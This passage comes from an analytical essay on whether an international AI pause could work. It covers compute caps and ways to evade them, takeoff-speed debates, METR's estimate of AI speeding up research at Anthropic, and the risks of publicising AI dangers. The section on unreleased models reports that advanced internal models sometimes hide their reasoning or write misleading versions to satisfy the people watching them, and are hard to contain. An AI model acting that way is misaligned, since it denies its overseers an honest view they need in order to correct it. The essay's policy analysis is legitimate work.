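To keep a cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it as fast as methods improved. At Tadepalli's pooled rate, MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall within five years to 10^22, which 16 H100s can do in about a week. At Ho's rate, it would have to fall to 10^19, which one H100 can do in less than three hours, and no inspection agency could enforce that.

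The higher figures are very uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and popular tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers have little data. Ho found that some ways of fitting a line to the data give absurd answers, such as a 30,000-fold gain in one year. He thinks gains of several times a year are real, partly because OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, which came out five years earlier and used about the same training compute. That difference implies a gain of twofold to fivefold a year.

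These estimates also come from a period when researchers had more compute every year, and a cap would change that. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older kinds of model with and without particular improvements. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, at 10^15 training operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to the size of recent frontier models, the gain was in the thousands.

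So much of what looks like a stream of new ideas may be the growing benefit of one or two old ones, as developers used them in larger and larger models. Improvements that worked equally well at any size gave a combined gain of only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. Under a fixed cap, developers would keep the gains they already had, but the benefit of the transformer would stop growing each year. This is a reason to take seriously the first row of the table, where the gain is only 1.09 times a year. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments no larger than 10^18 operations, extrapolated by a factor of 100,000, and did not test improvements in data.

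Ho thinks better data explains much of recent progress, which makes the lowest figure look too low. He points out that models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, although their training compute hardly grew. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap unless the agreement also forbade that.

A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods. A study described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the most important advances. In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most clever new algorithms would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error. Another commenter thought hardware restrictions would still not be enough, given enough time.

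I would guess a well-enforced cap loses strength more slowly than Ho's figure of tenfold a year, especially if governments also restrict research. It probably still loses a great deal within five years. A cap like MIRI's could give alignment research years more time, but relying on one for decades would be risky without an effective research ban.

### Ways around a limit on training

When European officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, so the compute used in that stage was a fair guide to how capable a model would be. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with staff of Google DeepMind, explains why this measure has become less reliable.

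One reason is reasoning training, a later stage in which a model practises working through problems step by step. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning model o1, which was probably built by training GPT-4o further with less than a tenth of its original training compute, scored 77 per cent. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training is meant to prevent developers from greatly improving the large models they already have.

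The reasoning model also used more compute on each answer. A limit on training does not prevent this, nor does it stop people from running many copies of a model or giving it better tools. Scher and colleagues see early signs that such methods may weaken the agreement they propose if governments wait too long. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments must also control its use, which requires more intrusive inspections.

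AI models still need chips to think for longer, so a government that knows where the chips are keeps some control. How much control it keeps depends on the price of long thinking. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, one researcher disputes that long thinking will stay expensive, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls so fast. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on the same science questions has been falling about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs 1,000 chips today would need about three after five years.

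Distillation also reduces the compute needed for training. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Regulators who count only the student's training will badly underestimate what it can do. But distillation mostly helps developers catch up, because training a student to match its teacher does not by itself produce a model better than any that exists. Some of the highest estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress may have the same limitation, since they measure how quickly developers match abilities that others have already reached.

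Developers can also spread one training run over several sites connected through the internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on machines in three continents. Under MIRI's rules, 60 unmonitored sites with 16 H100s each could reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about 12 days if the connections caused no delay. Slow connections would make the run longer, and somebody would have to buy all 960 chips without the coalition noticing. Evading the cap this way would therefore depend on getting the chips, which makes tracking sales more important than searching for large buildings.

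### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

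The gap may be wider than that in practice. *How far behind are open models*, a study on LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers had not seen. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not.

In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that other groups would match the first AGI "3 months or 2 years later". For current models, three months looks about right. If the leading American companies paused alone, users could switch within months to a downloadable model as good as theirs. The best open-weight model on Raschka's list, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so American law could not stop its developer from building a successor.

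A worldwide cap would also affect open-weight developers, since they too need large training runs. But no government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and each month without an agreement leaves more capable models in public hands. People who have these models could keep adding tools and training them further, and many would need too few chips for an inspector to notice.

Heim and colleagues distinguish between controlling who has the most capable model and preventing anyone from passing a certain level of ability. Restricting compute remains a good way to do the first, because the best models will come from the few organisations that can afford the most chips. A pause meant to prevent extinction is mostly aimed at the second, for which restricting compute becomes less effective every year as that level of ability becomes cheaper to reach.

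### Overhang when the chips are busy

Shulman and Sandberg's overhang consisted of ordinary computers that people had bought for other purposes and could switch to AI overnight. By contrast, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies that pay so much for chips are unlikely to leave many idle. This is closer to what Sandberg calls the hardware-limited case, in which the first human-level AI has little spare computing capacity to spread into.

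Some people have treated this as a reason to hurry. They argue that if developers always use nearly all the available hardware, AI will improve gradually and society will have time to adapt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the view that spare hardware is dangerous.

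They also doubt that chips already being in use would prevent a sudden jump. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might discover methods that let thousands of copies run on the same machines. There may be a lot of room for such discoveries, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

Chips used for training become free when the training ends. A language model uses roughly three times as many operations to learn from a word as to write one. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days. The same chips could then write about 45 trillion words in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. If each copy of the model writes 100 words a second without stopping, that is enough for about 52,000 copies. Real systems run less efficiently, but the company could still put many copies to work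 on the day it finished training, even if it had no idle hardware before then.

A pause could also create an overhang. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in autumn 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If that rate continued through a pause on training, capacity would be about 6 times as large after two years and 100 times as large after five. If methods also became 100 times as efficient, the first developer to resume after five years could have 10,000 times as much effective compute as before.

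Growth in computing power would probably slow during a pause, because companies buy AI chips largely to build better AI. In 2010 hardware improved whether or not AI did, so halting AI research would have had little effect on the chip industry. A training ban now would remove a large part of the demand, although people would still want chips to run existing models. Governments could also agree to limit the production of AI chips, which is easier to check than the progress of ideas.

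MIRI's draft agreement would let existing chips stay in use under supervision, so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement could then start training quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the chip factories instead, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much more time to intervene.

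## Would there be years of warning before superintelligence?

A pause takes time to arrange, because people have to see something that alarms them, and then governments have to agree on terms and send out inspectors. Countries first signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. So a pause on AI seems to need a period when ordinary people can use AI that impresses or frightens them but nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Before 2022, many of the people most worried about AI expected that period to last a few weeks or not to happen at all.

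### The argument for a sudden jump

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own programming would use each improvement to find the next one faster, so a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone reacted. Hanson thought progress came from many small ideas, which companies copy and buy from one another, so he saw little reason to think one team's program would outgrow the rest of the economy.

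Five years later, Yudkowsky tried to turn his side of the argument into a question economists could study. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Improvements presumably get harder to find. If an AI gains too little from each one to make up for that, its growth tapers off, and if it gains more than enough, its growth accelerates. His main evidence was the evolution of the human brain. Ape-like ancestors became people within a few million years, and he saw no sign that each step had taken longer than the one before. An AI would be improving the intelligence it used to find further improvements, whereas natural selection does not become more effective as brains improve.

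### No fire alarm

A government might fail to recognise the warning even if it came months ahead. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people would not agree that AGI was close even when it was.

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent. He concluded that people are less afraid of wasting effort than of looking foolish. Smoke in a corridor is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all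 leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, all of them open to dispute, but never a shared signal like an alarm.

He also thought experts were bad at seeing a breakthrough coming, because people who don't know how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, three years before he oversaw one himself.

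Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were in this position. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were scoring 50 or 60 per cent, and the researcher did not expect them to reach 80 or 90 in that time. A few months later the best score rose sharply, though it was still below 80 per cent.

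Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey of 352 researchers, whose forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do all occupations within 121 years, but every task within 44 years. He thought this showed that they were giving estimates they had no way to make. A commenter suggested another explanation for part of the gap. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them.

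MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the choice Yudkowsky gave his readers, which was to act without an alarm or fail to act until it was too late to help much. He was answering people who wanted to put off alignment research, and he did not discuss a pause, but the same reasoning applies to one. A campaign that waits for general agreement will start too late, whereas people could draft treaties and choose danger thresholds decades ahead. One commenter made a similar suggestion, noting that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If researchers picked a somewhat arbitrary advance beforehand and practised reacting to it, it might work as an alarm.

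### Christiano's doubling times

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, disagreed with the fast-takeoff view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he revived some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. He expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one year, and doubling over eight years before it first doubled in two.

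Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, and output that doubles in eight grows by about 9 per cent. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. If Christiano is right, everyone will see several years of growth far faster than any in history before the most extreme changes begin.

He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build one that is merely very powerful, and people will put it to use. That AI might raise growth to 50 per cent a year, and a later one to 100 per cent. He thought the gap between them would probably be years, not months or decades. He did not find the comparison with apes persuasive, because evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology. Once evolution began selecting for that ability in our ancestors, progress was quick.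 AI companies already try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to have missed such a large, easy improvement.

In Christiano's pattern, world output doubles over a given period only after it has doubled over a period four times as long. AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions and found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This gives Christiano some support, although any figure for the world economy in 4000 BC involves a lot of guesswork.

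The term "slow takeoff" has caused a good deal of confusion. Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and called one lasting months or years "moderate". Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that people often use "slow" to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff might well reach superintelligence earlier than a sudden one. Christiano had argued that slow takeoff means faster progress, since AI has larger effects on the world sooner. Yudkowsky, commenting in November 2021, found that phrasing disingenuous.

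Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this over several weeks at the end of 2021, partly in a live chat. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be much warning from the economy. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from transforming industries such as house-building and medicine, so economic growth could look ordinary until somebody built an AI that did not need anyone's permission. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but gave a fast one about one chance in three. Someone with those odds would have had good reason to prepare a pause campaign, because the campaign would probably have had several years to work.

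Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding events for which their theories led to clearly different predictions. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had given the result only about twice the probability that Christiano had, and a medal has little to do with how fast the world economy will grow.

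Tom Davidson, a researcher who later worked at the institute Forethought, built a model whose forecast fell between the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicted about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The reviewer compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to try. Four years is enough time for a treaty only if governments start near the beginning, while AI still cannot do most jobs.

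### Four years of chatbots

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause less than four months later. People have now been able to talk to an AI about almost any subject for just over four years, and no superintelligence has existed in that time.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay implied that there would be no such warning period. He listed three things that would convince leading scientists that AGI was near: seeing for themselves how to build it, no longer finding their own work difficult, and being very impressed by how smart their AI was. He described the last as an AI seeming smart in conversation, which he said meant "the AI actually being an AGI already." A later commenter asked whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI. In 2022 it was not. As with chess, machines could hold a good conversation before they could do most other intellectual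 work.

His claim about smoke has held up better. He predicted that shortly before the end some people would still point out that no AI was writing computer science papers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) reported that expert reviewers had "unambiguously rejected" research papers written by frontier AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues take this as evidence that AI cannot yet do open-ended research. Other people think they may soon be replaced by the same models.

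Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people would dare to say. He guessed that very shortly before AGI arrived, scientists might find it acceptable to say it was ten years away. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September 2026 that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", and experienced forecasters now expect AI to outperform top experts at nearly everything in a year or two. They can say this publicly without losing their reputations, even though many of their colleagues disagree.

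The four years show that useful and worrying AI can exist for a long time before superintelligence, but not that the last stretch will also be long. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined that a fully human-like AI needs three abilities, which developers achieve one at a time. By the time they add the last, they will have improved the other two far beyond human level, so the first AI with all three would already be superhuman in most respects. Present models fit the early part of this picture fairly well. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years, but reviewers still reject papers from agents working on their own. Anyone convinced by the commenter's picture should expect several years of uneven AI and then a short final step.

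Christiano's forecast has not had a proper test either, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. If AI that outperforms experts at nearly all tasks arrives in 2027 and output then doubles within a year, he will have been wrong. If companies and governments take a long time to put such AI to use, the economy could still double over four years first, and he would be right by his own definition. But a government that had been counting on rapid growth as its warning would then get that warning only after the dangerous system existed.

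### How fast could AI improve itself?

How the last stretch before superintelligence goes depends on what happens when AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether an AI that can do all the research work at a leading company, from thinking of questions to running experiments and training new models, could improve itself faster and faster on the chips it already has. Yudkowsky raised a similar question in 2013, but researchers now have some data on it.

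Software here means everything except the hardware: the design of the network, the training method, the data and the tools people add after training. Forethought collects estimates of how long developers have taken to halve the compute needed for a given result. The halving time was about 15 or 16 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for Go and 25 days for the computer game Dota, though the Dota figure comes from a rougher and shorter study. For language models, the estimates are 8 months for training compute and 3.6 months for the price of running the models. Forethought settles on about 6 months for both training and running.

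The decisive number, usually called r, is how many times software performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good. If r is one half, the research has to quadruple to make the software twice as good. Tom Davidson cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition.

Once AI does the research, software that is twice as good also provides twice as much research labour. If r is above 1, the added labour makes each doubling of software come sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because the remaining ideas are harder and the added labour doesn't fully compensate. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

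Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings would make the software 1,024 times as good, and the time they take depends very strongly on r:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1.4 | 2 weeks | 14 months |

At r = 1.2, the first five doublings take about twelve months and the next five about seven. A government that spent the first year deciding whether the acceleration was real would have only about seven months left to respond. At r = 0.7, the government could take a decade to decide. Because r is badly measured, and a modest difference in it has such a large effect, it is unclear whether there would be plenty of time for a pause or hardly any.

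Forethought finds that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown (r > 1). It concludes that the first AI able to automate all AI research could create far more advanced systems within months, even without more chips. It adds that limits on training compute would then become outdated very quickly, so governments would have to monitor research inside companies directly.

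### Scarce chips and harder ideas

AI research needs compute as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. An AI company that suddenly had a million excellent automated researchers might still have chips for only a few thousand experiments. Training each new generation of models can also take months. Forethought thinks these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but might not stop it, since better methods also let a company run more experiments and training runs on the same chips.

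A numerical example shows how much the first obstacle matters. Suppose software becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, while research labour grows 1.6-fold and the compute available for experiments grows fourfold. If labour alone drove the improvement, r would be about 2.7. But if compute contributes 40 per cent and labour 60 per cent, doubling labour alone counts as only 0.6 of a doubling of research effort. The combined effort has then been growing about 2.3-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.5 as long as both inputs keep growing together. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, the effective r is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, and the loop gradually slows.

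If software had instead been improving fourfold a year, r would be almost exactly 1. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to fiftyfold a year, so nobody can currently say whether r is above or below 1. These calculations count only efficiency gains. Forethought suspects that new abilities have mattered even more, and an AI that becomes a better researcher as well as a cheaper one would raise r.

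In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that claims of an intelligence explosion need extraordinarily good support, which their advocates have not given. He points out that steady exponential growth is usually not fast enough for an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. Bostrom had modelled much faster growth, with a first doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase by 17.9 months and an infinite value at 18 months.

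He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His example from computing is Moore's law, which chipmakers kept going from 1971 to 2014 by putting in vastly more money and people, although their research became eighteen times less productive.

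The fact that ideas get harder to find is a good reason to expect a lower r, but it does not show that r is below 1. Moore's law is a bad example for Thorstad because it implies a high r. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5 by Forethought's measure, far above the 1 needed for an explosion. Chip progress did not explode because the research was done by engineers rather than by the chips themselves, and the number of engineers could grow only as fast as companies could hire them.

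Thorstad's point about how long fast growth can last seems stronger. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it became infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion. In the model of AI research with r = 1.2, software likewise becomes infinitely good after about 27 months. This is impossible, so r must fall at some point. Data from the last few years of progress cannot show whether r will fall before or after AI becomes too powerful to stop, which is what matters for a pause.

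### The measurement at Anthropic

Until late 2026 this dispute was mostly about a future system. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an eleven-week investigation of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on compute and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The news agency AP (2026) reported the finding under a headline about calls for a slowdown.

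METR's researchers were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. But their estimates of how much faster progress had become ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the tests, and the estimate was 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Lorica notes that they also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

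A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the researchers themselves must have sped up much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes as follows:

- AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty.
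- Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed by now is larger, maybe tenfold.

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Cotra says a tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. If progress keeps compounding in this way, she thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

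The same numbers also allow a less alarming interpretation. If researchers work ten times as fast but AI improves only twice as fast, limited compute for experiments is already holding them back a great deal. Sceptics of a software explosion predicted this kind of bottleneck. Progress has still accelerated, though, and nobody knows how much more it would accelerate if researchers worked a hundred times as fast.

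Anthropic has come close to creating a fire alarm. Its safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The measured range is 1.1 to 2.9, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the threshold has been met, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Having the threshold is still more useful than having none, because the dispute is now over a number that outsiders can ask to see.

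### Forecasts for 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that real progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, they said, the takeoff from the first fully automated coder to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half.

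Their dates then moved closer, but unevenly. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. METR's report came less than three months later, and they took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent.

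In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The forecasters say slowing it is incredibly urgent, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

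The forecasters used several methods, which mostly agree. Extending the recent trend in how well AI chooses research directions gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company over one year. The group's forecasts also shifted a lot in three months and might shift back, though its two most recent revisions both moved to earlier dates.

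Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they expect different consequences. They think most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers, and that there is a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence also comes from such tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with AI-written research papers as models improve, which will be a fair test of their view.

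They also think human institutions will determine how fast AI changes society. Even if AI designs new drugs very quickly, somebody still has to test them on patients. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating it as the main way to keep people safe and would put more effort into making society resilient.

Yudkowsky had also expected institutions to keep AI out of much of the economy. He concluded that ordinary economic statistics would give no warning of a catastrophe, whereas Kapoor and colleagues conclude that there will be time to adapt. They differ on whether a superintelligence would have to wait for institutions. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, but it can put an automated researcher to work in its own data centre without approval, and a system that escapes from that data centre will not seek approval either. The argument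 made by Kapoor and colleagues therefore gives good grounds for expecting AI to affect hospitals and offices gradually, but it applies much less to the few months of research inside a laboratory that worry the forecasters.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

The warning period that began in 2022 depended on companies releasing their best models soon after building them. That practice may be ending. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been hard or even impossible to contain.

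Researchers used to rely on models writing out their reasoning step by step, which a person or another program could check. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people watching. This warning is much more specific than anything available in 2010, but it comes from anonymous sources, and the public cannot try the models.

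Some people inside the laboratories think the problems are fixable, while others now want companies to stop training new models entirely. People also disagree about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

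Withholding a dangerous model from release would keep it away from criminals, but it would also remove the public's main source of warning. Forethought describes a danger that comes from AI doing research inside a company, which does not require the company to release anything. People outside could still be judging the state of AI by last year's chatbot while the next several doublings happened inside the company.

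METR's investigation of Anthropic shows the current limits of outside checks. Its staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let them share their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. A government that wanted to use the remaining time for a pause would need inspectors with the right to see that evidence, and would need them before AI R&D had accelerated much further.

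## Did talking about the danger make it worse?

Before 2022, some people who feared advanced AI were wary of the whole subject because they thought publicity might help somebody build it. Anthropic later redacted METR's evidence for the same reason. This worry conflicted with campaigning for an international pause, which has to be done in public.

### Three ways publicity could do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogued ways true information can cause harm. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because somebody could use it as a recipe. The idea of making a bomb by splitting atoms was an idea hazard, because a capable physicist could work out the details alone. An attention hazard can exist even when the ideas and data are already public, because somebody who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public debate about the most frightening one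 saves them from having to search for it.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy backfires, since a rival who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He mentioned *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Something similar had happened on LessWrong in 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a post about a future AI that might punish people who had not helped to build it, and banned discussion of the topic. The post became one of the best-known things about the forum.

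Bostrom accepted that even thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, because people who have a good idea are tempted to share it. He wrote that "one likes to believe" the good outweighs the harm. Three years later he published *Superintelligence* for general readers, so he evidently didn't think the subject was too dangerous to discuss.

People worried about AI had three different harms in mind:

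- **Technical leakage.** Research on alignment might contain ideas that help people build more capable AI.
- **Recruitment.** Talk of superintelligence advertises an enormous prize, and ambitious people may start competing for it.
- **Political backlash.** A frightened public or government may respond badly, for example by starting a national project to build AGI before anyone else.

A researcher can prevent technical leakage by keeping methods private, without toning down public warnings, because a call for a pause need not contain any methods. Only recruitment and political backlash are reasons to avoid campaigning. Political backlash doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's catalogue, which covers true information, because a government might join a race after misunderstanding the warning.

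### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written by Nate Soares, announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. Soares gave five reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Half-formed ideas would not be of much use to outsiders.
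- Researchers would make progress faster if they did not have to explain themselves to a wide audience.
- Insights about alignment might lead to more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even if a worry later looked silly, staff could share an idea with one another first and assess its dangers only before publishing it.

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why the danger of sharing MIRI's results was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which controls rounding errors but doesn't make the computer any faster. Soares thought MIRI should share its results widely if they were like that. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which its own results would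 resemble, and finding out might take five or ten years.

He reported that the fear was already affecting the work. Researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. Their brainstorming went further at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

The announcement gives little evidence that MIRI was afraid of attention, though this policy is often cited as a sign that it was. Soares called well-targeted outreach "highly valuable" and said MIRI was leaving it to others because most people motivated by AGI safety were already doing it. None of the five reasons involves governments or rival companies noticing the field. MIRI was withholding its theorems, but it kept saying publicly that AGI might kill everyone.

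The secrecy probably didn't keep much from AI companies. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Outsiders cannot check whether any of the unpublished results would have been useful to a company, which is one of the drawbacks of keeping research secret.

### GPT-2

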